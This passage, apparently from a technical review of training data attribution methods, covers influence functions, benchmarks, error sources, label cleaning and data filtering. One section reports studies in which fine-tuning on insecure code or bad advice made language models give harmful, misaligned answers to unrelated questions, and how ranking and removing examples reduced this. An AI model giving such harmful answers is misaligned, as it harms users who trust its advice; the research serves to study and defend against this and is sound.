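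Influence functions can also score higher than they do in the table. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) calculates the inverse-Hessian part of the formula more accurately and reaches an LDS of about 0.5 in many settings. Averaging over several models often raises it to 0.6. On a convolutional network, the two techniques together scored 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC.

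### What the language-model benchmark adds

The made-up facts in the table come from CATT, a 2026 benchmark. Its developers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on fictitious functions and rules, so the model could have learned each fact only from the documents that taught it. They then measured what share of those documents each method ranked at the top. They trained three models per dataset, each with a different seed, to show how much the results vary between runs.

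The developers traced much of the failure to two ordinary choices, training on cross-entropy and averaging over the document. The cross-entropy gradient for a word is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that word. When the model predicts the crucial word with 99% confidence, this factor reduces the word's gradient to a hundredth of what it would otherwise be. Averaging then combines that small gradient with those of all the other words, so it has little effect on the result.

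Removing the factor and keeping only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised Grad-Dot's recall from 0.01 to 1.00 in one test. On the separate retraining test, the same two changes increased the accuracy drop from 7% to 23% for Grad-Dot and from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC. Removing the factor alone increased TRAK's accuracy drop from 8% to 40%. A poor result for gradient similarity may therefore be due as much to the choice of loss as to the method. But the model trained on cross-entropy, so the altered scores no longer estimate how much each document lowered the loss.

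Recall also measures something different from influence. BM25, a search formula that matches words and ignores the model, did well throughout CATT. Earlier benchmarks gave mixed results on whether it beats gradient methods. A method that finds the right document may just be good at matching text, so the retraining results are stronger evidence of influence.

### Where the errors come from

Deng and colleagues divide the errors of unrolled scores into three kinds:

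- Configuration errors arise when the formula describes a different training procedure from the real one. The main example is using an SGD formula for a model trained with AdamW.
- Algorithm errors come from approximations, chiefly treating the effect of removal as linear.
- System errors come from rounding and from GPU calculations that don't repeat exactly. These were relatively small.

Once the formula matched the optimizer, almost all of the remaining error came from estimating how removal changes the parameters, rather than from the last step of converting that change into a change in test loss.

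The error grows with the learning rate, because a larger rate makes each step less linear, and with the number of remaining steps, because each one adds its own error. For a small fully connected network trained with SGD and scored with the matching formula, the correlation with TSLOO was 0.35 at a learning rate of 0.01, 0.71 at 0.001 and 0.94 at 0.0001. On a convolutional network, however, the correlation peaked at 0.81 and fell to about 0.6 at lower rates, so a small learning rate doesn't guarantee a good ranking. Near the end of AdamW training, scores from its matching formula ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates tested.

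Wang, Song and colleagues prove that the error can stay bounded however long training lasts. Their proof assumes that longer runs use smaller learning rates, with the maximum rate proportional to one over the square root of the number of steps, so it does not rule out errors that build up.

Deng and colleagues also derived a proxy for the error that doesn't require retraining. Let d be the estimated effect of removing an example on the parameters at step t. The error that this step adds to parameter i is roughly proportional to

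ηₜ [‖d‖² / √v̂ᵢ + (Hd)ᵢ² / v̂ᵢ],

where ‖d‖ is the length of d, H is the Hessian of the batch loss and v̂ᵢ is Adam's average squared gradient for that parameter. The first term reflects changes in the curvature of the loss, and the second comes from Adam's rescaling. Both contain the square of d, so an example with twice the effect has about four times the error. The biggest scores are therefore the ones most in need of checking.

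The proxy is the sum of these terms over the remaining steps. Its Spearman correlation with the true error was between 0.83 and 0.89 in four tests, each with 4,992 training examples. Computing the proxy takes one more Hessian calculation per step than AdamW-influence.

The proxy is useful for deciding which scores to verify by replay, but it has only been shown to work on two small MNIST networks. It measures parameter error, some of which may not affect the test loss. It also assumes that the score already matches the optimizer, so it can't detect when an SGD formula has been applied to an AdamW run.

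### Noise between training runs

Replay avoids the variation between seeds that can hide a single example's effect in ordinary leave-one-out retraining. Suppose the final test loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.01, and removing an example raises the average loss by 0.0005. Measuring that rise with a standard error of half its size would take 3,200 runs with the example and 3,200 without it. If removing a group of examples raises the loss 20 times as much, eight runs of each kind give the same relative precision.

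Noise between training runs complicates the case against influence functions. Wang, Song and colleagues cite Søgaard and colleagues (2021) among several earlier reports that influence functions correlate weakly with leave-one-out effects. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* argues that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". Even a perfect estimate of the average effect would correlate poorly with measurements from a handful of runs. Ilyas and Engstrom make the same point by splitting the expected squared error of a prediction into two parts. One is the squared gap between the prediction and the average outcome, which a better method can reduce. The other is the variance of the outcome between seeds, which no method that uses only the data can reduce.

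If the effects of single examples are too noisy to measure, a low correlation can be misleading, but this doesn't show that the scores are right. Such noisy effects can neither support nor refute a method, so tests on larger groups of examples, or on the same example over many seeds, are still necessary.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* also argues for predicting the whole range of outcomes across seeds instead of just the average. Its method takes several trained models, estimates how removing data would have changed each one, and compares the results before and after removal. In a small regression problem, removing one training point shifted the average prediction most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made the predictions vary far more between runs. Ordinary influence scores would have missed the second point's importance.

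On MNIST, the researchers used the same idea to find examples whose removal would make a prediction more consistent between seeds, and retraining without them confirmed the effect. They suggest extending LDS to test whether scores predict changes in the spread of results as well as in the average. The spread may well matter more to a developer who needs repeatable results.

Fixing the seed avoids the noise, but the conclusion then applies only to runs with that seed. Block rankings from different *MathaMAGICal* runs had near-zero agreement, so a score can pass a replay test and still predict little about the next run. Broader patterns did carry over between runs, such as which types of data had the most extreme scores.

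### Should a credit score have to pass?

Retraining is arguably the wrong test for TracIn and In-Run Data Shapley, because their scores measure how much each example contributed to a run that has already happened. In the example with two copies of A, a score of zero for each copy would match the leave-one-out result, even though the copies contributed to the run.

That defence holds as long as people use the scores only as credit. But a developer who deletes the lowest-scoring examples is predicting that the next model will be better without them, and a lawyer who argues that a model could not have produced a passage without a certain book is also making a claim about the effect of removing data. Both claims need evidence from removing the data, whatever the score was designed to measure. Similarly, Matlin and colleagues argue that evidence that data contributed in the past does not establish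 that it will be useful in a later training decision.

Credit scores also need their own tests. They should add up to the fall in loss and predict the effect of leaving an example out of a single training step. If a score fails these tests, the distinction between credit and removal doesn't explain the failure.

### Diagnosing a failed check

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
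| Scores in a batch don't add up to the drop in test loss | Wrong sign or learning rate, wrong optimizer formula, or steps too large for a linear approximation | Repeat one step with plain SGD and a much smaller learning rate. If the gap remains, look for a bug |
| The same examples top the list for every test example | Long gradients dominate the scores | Compare the ranking with cosine similarity |
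| Scores predict the immediate change in loss but not the result of a replay | Later training erases or amplifies the effect | Try an unrolled score, or replay from a later step |
| Scores work for late examples but not early ones | Approximation errors build up over the remaining steps | Score a shorter stretch of training, and replay the examples with the largest error proxy |
| Some scores are infinite or undefined | The derivative grows too large over a long run | Use a shorter stretch. If clipping fixes the numbers, measure the LDS again |
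| Rankings change with the seed | The effects are specific to one run, or there are too few retrained models | Average over seeds, or score groups of similar examples |
| Removing the top example changes nothing | Near-copies remain, or seed noise hides the effect | Remove the whole group of copies, and retrain on the unchanged data to measure the noise |
| Removing the top group hurts no more than removing a random one | The ranking is uninformative for this test example, or the group is too small | Try larger groups and more seeds, then another method on the same groups |
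| Word search finds the same documents | The score may be matching text | Reword the test example, and add irrelevant documents that use its wording |

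## Explaining a model's behaviour by which examples mattered and when

An influence score explains the loss on a particular text, but people usually want to explain a behaviour, such as a wrong answer or a habit of giving dangerous advice. Explaining a behaviour takes four steps: expressing it as a loss, scoring the training examples against that loss, reading the examples at both ends of the ranking, and testing the suspected causes by changing the training data.

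### Turning a behaviour into a loss

To explain a single wrong answer, the user must decide which label to give the test example. Suppose a classifier mistakes a dog for a wolf. If the test example is correctly labelled "dog", the training examples behind the mistake raised its loss, so they appear as opponents, but if it is labelled "wolf", the same examples appear as proponents.

With only two classes, the two rankings at any one checkpoint are exact opposites. If s is the model's raw score for "wolf" and p is the probability it gives that label, the gradient of the loss is −(1 − p)∇s for the label "wolf" and p∇s for "dog". These gradients point in opposite directions, and any difference in their lengths doesn't affect the rankings. With more classes, the rankings are no longer exact opposites, so both are worth computing.

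A habit appears across many answers, so its loss has to cover many texts. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, wanted to know which training examples had made a language model give harmful answers. They collected ten answers to each of 44 questions and had a second model grade every answer from 0 to 9, with low grades for harmful ones. They then weighted each answer's gradient by how far its grade was from the average for that question. As a loss, with the sign convention used here, this amounts to

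behaviour loss = Σ (average grade for the question − grade of the answer) × loss on the answer.

If three answers to a question have grades of 1, 4 and 7, their weights are 3, 0 and −3. A training example gets a positive score if it made the first answer more likely relative to the third. An effect that makes all the answers about equally more likely, such as an improvement in the model's English, roughly cancels out, whereas a plain average over the harmful answers would have counted it in the example's score.

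### Reading and testing the ranking

Proponents suggest where the model learned a behaviour, and opponents show which training examples counteracted it. Garima and colleagues examined the top proponents and opponents that TracInCP found for a random sample of handwritten digits. The proponents looked like the test image, and so did the opponents, almost pixel by pixel. An opponent that closely resembles the test image usually has a different label, so it shows which labels are hard for the model to tell apart. Representer points, an older method, sometimes picked opponents that looked nothing like the test image.

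The top-ranked examples still need testing, because it is easy to invent a story that connects them to the prediction. When there are few candidates, a more exact method can help before any retraining. *Small edits, large models* (2026), which examines how advocacy on Wikipedia shapes the values of language models, had only 72 documents to compare. It ranked them by gradient similarity with TrackStar, then used MAGIC to estimate how removing each one would change the loss, with five seeds for each of two sets of questions. In the software it used, the most helpful documents have the most negative MAGIC scores, so anyone combining the two rankings must first reverse one of them.

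### Tracing facts

A factual answer is often easy to trace because the documents the model learned it from tend to use the same words, so simple search is hard to outperform. The table shows results on CATT, the benchmark of made-up facts in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. Each figure is the average share of the relevant documents that a method found, over tests with between 1 and 50 documents per fact.

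| Method | Ordinary loss, whole document | Log-odds loss, ten top tokens |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| TracIn with cosine similarity | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| TracIn, layer by layer | 0.04 | 0.99 |
| TracIn with cosine similarity, layer by layer | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| BM25 word search | 0.96 | – |

The log-odds loss, −log(p/(1 − p)) for a correct word with probability p, removes the factor 1 − p discussed earlier. With this loss, layer-by-layer TracIn slightly outperformed BM25, but it was the best of several variants on the same benchmark, so it may do less well elsewhere. Plain TracIn barely improved with the new loss, while the cosine versions improved a lot but varied widely between seeds.

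BM25 found every relevant document when there was one per fact, and 89% of them when there were 50. *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (2026) also notes that BM25 often traces facts well. *OLMoTrace* (2025) searches trillions of training tokens for passages that share wording with a model's output, on the assumption that such passages are likely to have influenced that output. Its developers consider influence functions intractable at this scale.

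That assumption is reasonable for a rare fact or a quotation. It is weaker for common knowledge, which the model could have learned from thousands of other documents, and it fails when the behaviour and its cause have no words in common. For facts, it makes sense to search first and then use gradient scores to choose among the matches.

### Tracing harmful behaviour

Word search is of little use for explaining emergent misalignment. Developers fine-tune a model on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, and the model starts giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code.

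In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tested whether gradients connect the code to those answers. They took two models fine-tuned on insecure code, asked them questions unrelated to programming, and kept only the answers a Claude model judged clearly misaligned. They then scored 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones by their average gradient similarity to these answers. A randomly chosen insecure example outscored a randomly chosen secure one 60% of the time on a Qwen model and 87% of the time on a Mistral model, compared with 50% by chance.

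The Mistral result is strong, but both models had trained on the insecure examples and not on the secure ones, so some of the difference may reflect how well the models already fitted each kind of code. Scoring the same examples against harmless answers would help to separate this effect from a link between insecure code and harm. If insecure code scored higher there too, the link would not be specific to harm.

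Paulo and colleagues went further by retraining. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, ranked the examples using the behaviour loss above, removed a fifth, and trained again. They repeated each experiment with 12 combinations of seed and data order. They compared this with a simpler baseline, WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful questions and answers.

| Examples removed | Share of answers that were misaligned |
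|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| 20% most influential (EK-FAC) | about 40% |
| 20% least influential (EK-FAC) | almost 55% |
| 20% most harmful (WildGuard) | no significant change |
| 20% least harmful (WildGuard) | about 47% |

Cosine similarity at the final checkpoint did almost as well as EK-FAC across three datasets of bad advice, and it is much faster to compute. When the researchers trained models on separate tenths of the data, ranked by influence score, the misalignment rate generally rose with the score, including in the middle of the ranking. The rate was about 20 percentage points higher for the top tenth than for a random tenth, and about 20 points lower for the bottom tenth.

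This may partly reflect how well each example teaches bad advice. Training on only the least influential 20% of examples also reduced bad answers within the original subject, from about 95% to just under 80%. A high score therefore doesn't show that an example is especially likely to spread harm to other subjects.

WildGuard's task was also difficult because every training example was harmful, so it had to rank them by degree of harm. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of good advice, WildGuard separated good from bad almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998 compared with 0.92 for EK-FAC (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The paper gives inconsistent accounts of which method then worked better for filtering, first reporting a tie and later a win for EK-FAC. A classifier is the obvious first choice if the aim is only to separate harmful examples from harmless ones.

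In all ten of the other Qwen and Llama models tested, removing the most influential fifth of the examples left less misalignment than removing the least influential fifth. But scores from a different model recovered only part of the effect of using a model's own scores.

*Concept Influence* (2026) also ranks fine-tuning examples and retrains on filtered data, measuring two traits, "evil" and sycophancy. Its datasets include insecure code, bad medical advice and incorrect solutions to maths problems. It finds that examples of the same kind differ in how much misalignment they cause, so labelling each one good or bad loses information.

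Scores for whole examples don't show which words caused the harm. *TAME* (Masud and Parvez, 2026) measured how much fine-tuning had raised the probability of each token in 6,849 examples of medical advice. This method doesn't use gradient similarity and needs only forward passes through the model. The top 5% of tokens accounted for 32% of the total. On a Llama model, these tokens included fewer medical terms and more expressions of unwarranted certainty than expected.

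Masud and Parvez then fine-tuned new models while leaving the high-scoring tokens out of the loss. Misalignment fell 23-fold on Llama and 36-fold on Qwen, while leaving out the same number of random tokens made no difference. The score measures only what fine-tuning taught most strongly and doesn't refer to the harmful answers, so the evidence that these tokens caused the misalignment comes entirely from the retraining.

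### Texts that share only a topic

Word search also works poorly when an output shares its subject with a training text but not its wording. Wang and colleagues tested this with In-Run Data Shapley. They had GPT-4 write four versions of each of three training texts, which came from Wikipedia, CNN and a Princeton University website: the original passage inside a writing exercise, a paraphrase, a looser paraphrase, and a new piece on a related topic. They used each version as a test example and recorded where the original ranked among about 320,000 training texts.

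| Test text | In-Run, first-order | In-Run, second-order | Influence function | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the original | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paraphrase | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Looser paraphrase | 32 | 32 | 39 | 1.6 |
| Related topic | 146 | 142 | 292 | 20,917 |

First-order In-Run Data Shapley ranked the source in the top 0.05% of training texts for the related topic, while BM25 ranked it only in the top 7%. But BM25 did much better than the gradient scores on the looser paraphrase, probably because GPT-4 had kept the names of people and organisations.

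These averages cover only three texts, and the related-topic versions were not all independent of the originals. GPT-4 wrote each version after being given the original as an example. One version, a story about a classical violinist who discovers jazz, shares almost no wording with its source, a passage about a Malaysian band. But the CNN source begins with the morning after Barack Obama's election, and its related-topic version begins with the morning after a Supreme Court ruling. Both openings include a New York Times headline, and both texts go on to describe tears and gracious opponents.

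It would also help to know how other training texts about musicians ranked for the violinist story. If many ranked as high as the passage about the band, the score reflected their shared subject, and the passage had no special role as the source of the story.

*In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* repeated the experiment with a smaller model, DistilGPT-2, and with paraphrases written by DeepSeek. Most of the results were much worse, even though there were only about 1,000 training texts to rank this time.

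| Test text | In-Run, SGD formula | In-Run, Adam formula | Influence function | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the original | 166 | 3.4 | 141 | 1 |
| Paraphrase | 150 | 6.6 | 152 | 1.4 |
| Looser paraphrase | 193 | 97 | 153 | 170 |
| Related topic | 233 | 69 | 150 | 328 |

The SGD formula ranked the source 166th of 1,000 on average, even when the test text was a nearly verbatim copy of it. In the earlier experiment, the same formula ranked the source first of 320,000. The researchers present this as evidence that scores must match the optimizer, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues also trained with AdamW and scored the run as if it had used SGD.

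Another possible cause is that training texts with large gradients dominated every influence-function ranking. The source's average rank in that column stays between 141 and 153 whatever the test text, which suggests that the method produced much the same ranking each time. The texts may also have been very short. The only source printed in the paper is a single sentence about the seizure of an arsenal, with few distinctive words to affect the gradient.

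Adam's formula gives less weight to parameters whose gradients are usually large. This may correct for this problem even if it doesn't describe training more accurately. Adding cosine similarity to the comparison would show how much of the improvement comes from rescaling alone.

The two papers' related-topic results are not directly comparable. The related-topic example printed in the Adam paper, about opposing forces temporarily taking over a military installation, is a vague summary of its source. That may be why the Adam formula did better on related topics than on looser paraphrases.

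### Influence and copyright

Wang and colleagues argue that their result matters for copyright. Disputes over generative AI usually concern output that reproduces protected text almost word for word. The researchers argue that if a text also contributes to output that looks nothing like it, its owner should in some cases receive a share of the royalties.

The experiment gives this argument only limited support. GPT-4 wrote the violinist story, and the score measures how much the passage about the band helped a different model, GPT-2, to predict it. A rank also doesn't show the size of the contribution. Most scores were close to zero, so even the 146th-highest could be a tiny part of the total. A positive score assigns the passage some credit for the prediction, but GPT-2 might have predicted the story just as well without it.

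A passage can also contribute to a model's output without the output infringing the passage's copyright. Copyright generally protects the way an author expresses something, but not facts, topics or general ideas. If GPT-2 learned from the passage how people write about musicians, it learned something that copyright doesn't usually protect. An influence score can't settle whether a developer may copy the passage for training, which is a separate legal question.

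The argument works better as a case for a new policy. A government or an AI company could decide to pay people whose work improves a model, whether or not the output copies that work. But the owners of the work would need to trust the scores, and in the Adam experiment, the average rank of the source of a nearly verbatim text was 3 or 166, depending on the formula.

### How the value of data changes during training

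Scores computed along the training run can show when an example mattered as well as how much. Wang and colleagues tracked which parts of the Pile helped GPT-2 predict a mathematical text over the first 10,000 steps. Scientific papers from arXiv contributed far more than their share of the data would suggest. General web pages helped during the first few steps, but their value soon turned negative and then approached zero. Each source's share of the total contribution changed quickly at first and later settled.

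The researchers suggest that general text teaches basic grammar and common knowledge, which the model needs before it can benefit from specialised material. This is plausible, but the result is for a single mathematical text. Their method of calculating the shares may also exaggerate the pattern, because they left out any domain whose total was negative, and the other shares rose whenever a domain dropped out. If the totals were cumulative, they would also have become steadier over time, because each new step would make up a smaller part of the sum.

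Wang, Song and colleagues used data value embedding on their Pythia-410M run to estimate how much each batch influenced the final model. They found three phases:

- a brief period of very high influence at the start, lasting less than 4% of training
- a long period of low influence
- a gradual rise, in which later batches had more influence than earlier ones

Their explanation combines the length of the gradients with the erasing effect of later training. Gradients start long and shrink quickly, so the first examples make large changes to the model that the later, smaller gradients don't fully erase. After about 2,000 steps, the gradients shrink much more slowly, so examples differ mainly in how many later steps have weakened their effect.

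Suppose each later step removes 0.01% of an example's remaining effect. After 10,000 steps, 37% of the effect is left, and after 20,000 steps, 14% is left. If all gradients have the same length, an example's influence therefore rises steadily the later it is used in training. An example used 20,000 steps before the end would need a gradient more than seven times as long to match the influence of one used at the last step.

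An example can lose influence in this way without the model forgetting its content. As with the quantum computing text mentioned earlier, the model may retain everything it learned from the example because it learned the same things again from similar texts.

When an example appears in training can hide its effect even on an exact copy of itself. Wang, Song and colleagues trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles for three epochs and used a copy of a training text about a military video game as the test example. After the first epoch, a text about the history of war ranked higher than the original. The researchers explain that the original had appeared during the period of low influence. After the second and third epochs, the original had the highest score.

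### Patterns that may come from the schedule or the score

The three phases may partly result from the learning rate. The researchers raised it over the first 2,000 steps and then lowered it gradually, so the early peak coincides with the warmup. To compare batches more fairly, they also divided each batch's influence by its learning rate, so the plotted values can differ greatly from the influence a batch actually had. If the warmup was linear, the learning rate at step 100 was a twentieth of its maximum, and the actual early peak would be much lower than the plotted one. The actual rise at the end would also be smaller, because the learning rate was falling.

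The early peak is also open to doubt because its explanation relies on long gradients producing large changes to the model, as they do in SGD. The run used AdamW, which rescales gradients, and clipped any batch gradient longer than 1, so a long gradient at the start had less effect than the SGD formula assumes. Repeating the analysis with AdamW-influence would test this.

Other results suggest that the phases are not purely artefacts. The late rise disappeared when the researchers continued training an already pretrained GPT-2 on the Pile, which would be surprising if the rise came from dividing by the learning rate. It returned when they trained the pretrained model on a smaller set of Wikipedia articles, which they attribute to overfitting. Choosing training data carefully in only the early and late phases also helped almost as much as doing so throughout training.

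The learning rate also makes it harder to interpret the earlier finding that different CIFAR-10 checkpoints exposed mislabelled photographs from different classes. Garima and colleagues had cut the learning rate to a tenth between the 30th checkpoint and the 150th. A lower rate lets a network learn finer distinctions, so the change may reflect the cut as much as a natural order in which networks learn classes. The cut can't affect the ranking directly, because every score at a checkpoint is multiplied by the same rate.

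*Dynamic Influence Tracker* (Xu and Wu, 2025) studies timing more directly by estimating how leaving an example out of training would alter the change in test loss between any two chosen steps. Unlike TracIn, it can give an example a nonzero score for a period when the example wasn't used in training.

To look for patterns, they first measured the effects by retraining. They chose 256 examples, retrained each epoch without each one in turn, and sorted the examples into four groups. On handwritten digits, a small neural network had these shares:

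| Pattern | Share of examples |
|---|---|
| Stable influence | 67% |
| Rising influence ("late bloomers") | 21% |
| Falling influence ("early influencers") | 10% |
| Highly fluctuating influence | 3% |

Stable examples were the largest group for every model and dataset, making up between 65% and 98% of the examples. The shares of the other groups sometimes varied widely between runs. For a convolutional network on the same digits, late bloomers made up 12% of the examples, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points.

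The group names can also mislead. Xu and Wu standardised the effects within each epoch, so the groups describe an example's influence relative to the others in that epoch. Suppose the average effect stays at zero while the standard deviation across examples falls from 0.01 to 0.001 as training converges. An example whose effect falls from 0.01 to 0.002 then rises from 1 to 2 on the standardised scale, and would look like a late bloomer even though its effect had fallen by 80%.

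Xu and Wu also compared rankings from early and late in training, and the agreement varied widely. For the same type of neural network, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.18 on handwritten digits and 0.57 on newsgroup posts. For logistic regression, which has no hidden layers, it was 0.15 on the digits and 0.78 on the newsgroup posts, the lowest and highest of the correlations. Xu and Wu describe the agreement as consistently low, which doesn't fit the newsgroup results, and attribute this to neural networks learning in stages. But logistic regression's rankings also changed, so changing influence can't be unique to deep learning.

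Influence rankings from the middle of training had correlations between 0.72 and 0.89 with rankings from the whole run, which suggests that the middle may be enough to estimate influence for all of it. Some of this agreement is automatic, because the whole run includes the middle. The early stage did nearly as well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.91.

A cleaner way to test timing would be to insert the same few texts at different points in otherwise identical runs, once with a constant learning rate and once with the usual schedule. Comparing the final loss with and without each insertion would show how much of the pattern comes from the schedule, and it wouldn't require an influence formula.

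## Using the scores to clean and select training data

Developers also use influence scores to choose training data. They look for wrong labels, filter a dataset before retraining, or pick the examples for each batch during training.

### Finding wrong labels

The usual way to look for wrong labels is to measure each training example's influence on itself, called self-influence. Using the same example for z and z′ in the TracInCP formula gives

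self-influence of z = Σ ηᵢ × (length of ∇ℓ(wᵢ, z))², summed over the checkpoints.

An example's influence score on itself is never negative, and it is large when the model keeps failing to predict the example's label. Mislabeled examples tend to score high because similar examples with correct labels push the model toward a different label.

Suppose the training set contains ten copies of A, but one has the label −1 instead of 1. Training converges to a prediction equal to the average label, 0.8. A correctly labelled copy then has an error of 0.2 and a squared gradient length of 0.04. The mislabelled copy has an error of 1.8 and a squared gradient length of 3.24, which is 81 times as large.

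If nine of the ten labels were wrong, the prediction would settle at −0.8 and the one correct copy would have the highest score. Self-influence therefore finds labels that disagree with the rest of the data. It can miss a systematic mistake, such as an annotator labelling every wolf as a dog.

The procedure is:

1. Train on the data as they are, and save checkpoints from before the model has fitted every label.
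2. Compute the self-influence of each example. This doesn't require any test examples, and ghost clipping supplies the gradient lengths.
3. Sort the examples, and have a person check them from the top down and correct the wrong labels.
4. Retrain, and measure accuracy on examples whose labels someone has verified.

Garima and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. To imitate realistic mistakes, they trained a network on the correct labels, then changed 10% of the labels to the incorrect class with the highest predicted probability. A new network trained on the altered data fitted 99.6% of the training labels, but its test accuracy fell from 93.4% to 87.0%. Because it had learned nearly all the wrong labels by the end of training, its final gradients would have done little to reveal them.

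TracInCP placed more than 80% of the 5,000 wrong labels in the top fifth of its ranking, while influence functions and representer points placed fewer than half in theirs. Someone checking the 10,000 photographs in TracInCP's top fifth would still have found that more than half were correctly labelled. Correcting the errors TracInCP found raised test accuracy more than correcting those found by the other methods.

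Later comparisons show a smaller advantage. In a test on MNIST with 20% of labels changed at random, *f-INE* performed almost identically to TracIn and only about 4% better than influence functions. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) compared scores across 22 settings. Its own label-swap score, which uses only the final model, beat every other final-model score in all 22 settings. It did not differ significantly from TracIn, which used all the saved checkpoints, so following the training run is not the only good way to find wrong labels.

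Simple methods can also do better when data are scarce. Wang and colleagues mislabelled 10% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs in the test where retraining-based Data Shapley had an AUC of only 0.58. KNN-Shapley, which values an example by how much it helps a nearest-neighbour classifier, had an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for In-Run Data Shapley and 0.65 for influence functions.

### Why correct examples also rank high

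A long gradient shows only that the model fits an example poorly. At (0,0) with a learning rate of 0.1, the outlier C from earlier, with x = (1, −0.8) and y = 20, has a self-influence of 65.6, compared with 0.1 for A. C's score would be the same whether the label 20 was a typing error for 2 or the correct value for an unusual case.

*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) ranked the original MNIST digits by self-influence, without changing any labels. Many of the highest-ranked digits were ambiguous or badly distorted, or looked like a different digit. *Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation* (2025) explains that the model may not learn enough from other examples to handle an outlier, so it has to learn the outlier mainly from that example itself, whether or not the label is right.

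Deleting everything at the top of the ranking would therefore remove rare but correct examples, which may be the hardest to replace. Comparing self-influence with influence from other examples is a partial remedy. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* divides each self-influence score by the total score of the ten top-ranked training examples, or the top 100 for one type of network.

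*A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (Myrtakis, 2025) tested several influence signals on image and tabular data. Self-influence was effective at finding wrong labels, but none of the signals could detect anomalous examples. This may be because a network can easily learn the label of an anomalous input if the input has a distinctive feature.

A good way to check the ranking is to mix a random sample into the examples sent for inspection, without telling the inspector which are which. If the top-ranked examples contain hardly more errors than the random ones, the ranking saves little work. If most of the top-ranked examples belong to one rare class, they probably rank high because they are difficult rather than because they contain errors.

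### Filtering the Pile

To filter a dataset, developers score its examples against a validation set, remove the ones with the lowest scores, and train a new model on the rest. Wang and colleagues did this with GPT-2, training it on the Pile for 20,000 steps while computing In-Run Data Shapley. About 16% of the texts had negative second-order values. They removed these texts and trained another model on the rest for 10,000 steps. It reached a test loss of 3.75 in about 25% fewer steps than the original run. First-order scores gave a similar saving, and they saw the same pattern with Pythia-410M.

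Some of the removed texts were obviously useless. Many documents from PubMed Central, a medical archive, consisted entirely of spaces, and others were long lists of meaningless numbers or symbols. But some texts with negative values looked normal. Wang and colleagues suspect that these differed too much from the validation texts.

The comparison with unfiltered training is reasonably fair. The second run was too short to use all the remaining texts, so the smaller dataset size did not by itself affect the filtered model's results. The experiment doesn't show whether the scores were necessary. Filtering with influence functions also sped up training, though slightly less, and a simple rule that deletes blank pages and lists of numbers might have produced some of the speedup with almost no computation.

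The scoring run also took 20,000 steps, far more than filtering saved. Even if the filtered model needed all 10,000 of its steps to reach the target loss, the original run would have needed about 13,300, so filtering saved at most about 3,300 steps. The filtered data would have to be used for at least six similar runs to make up for the scoring. But if the developers would have done the first run anyway, first-order scoring adds only about 8% to it, the equivalent of 1,600 steps.

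The scoring run used 16 texts of up to 1,024 tokens per step, so it covered at most 330 million tokens, about 3% of the 10-billion-token sample the texts came from. Scoring the whole sample this way would take about 30 times as long.

MATES, a method from 2024, avoids this by training a small model to predict influence. As Deng and colleagues describe it, MATES first probes the main model to measure the influence of some texts directly, without the gradient approximation. The small model learns from these measurements and can then score other texts with much less computation. Developers must refresh it periodically, because the main model benefits from different texts as training proceeds.

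Fan and colleagues describe data filtering for large language models as dominated by static filters, such as small text classifiers and quality ratings from another language model. These filters score each text once, before training, and developers can reuse the scores for any model. An influence-based filter has to improve on them enough to justify the extra computation.

### Removing the worst examples

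*In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* compares score-based filtering with random removal, a control that filtering experiments need. The researchers fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, on 5,000 examples from SST-2, which contains film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. They then removed the lowest-scoring, highest-scoring or randomly chosen examples, retrained, and measured average accuracy over three seeds on 872 validation sentences.

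| Optimizer and share removed | Lowest scores removed | Random examples removed | Highest scores removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, 10% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 85.6% |
| AdamW, 20% | 87.2% | 86.8% | 86.1% |
| AdamW, 30% | 86.8% | 86.0% | 85.0% |
| SGD, 10% | 83.9% | 81.3% | 81.2% |
| SGD, 20% | 82.3% | 77.1% | 76.5% |
| SGD, 30% | 71.2% | 67.6% | 63.8% |

The order is the same in every row, which is good evidence that the scores are informative. But the AdamW differences are small. At 20%, the model got only about three more of the 872 sentences right when the lowest-scoring examples were removed instead of random ones. The table also has no result for the full dataset, so it doesn't show that removing these examples is better than keeping them.

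The experiment used SGD scores only for models trained with SGD, so it doesn't test using them to filter data for Adam, although the researchers take the poorer SGD results as a warning against this. Removing low-scoring data beat random removal by 2.6 to 5.2 percentage points under SGD, compared with 0.3 to 1.7 under AdamW. The SGD results were poorer because SGD trained a less accurate model in this setting.

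Keeping only the best examples is harder than removing the worst. Wang and colleagues trained an image classifier on the highest-scoring part of their 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, again with 10% of them mislabelled:

| Share kept | Random | In-Run, second-order | LESS | KNN-Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 35.0% | 34.2% | 31.4% | 35.4% |
| 40% | 46.1% | 47.3% | 46.0% | 47.8% |
| 60% | 52.5% | 54.4% | 54.1% | 52.5% |
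| 80% | 55.9% | 58.0% | 58.2% | 56.3% |

When only 200 photographs remained, selecting by most of the scores did worse than choosing at random, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a loss of variety. When 800 remained, In-Run Data Shapley and LESS each beat random choice by more than two percentage points.

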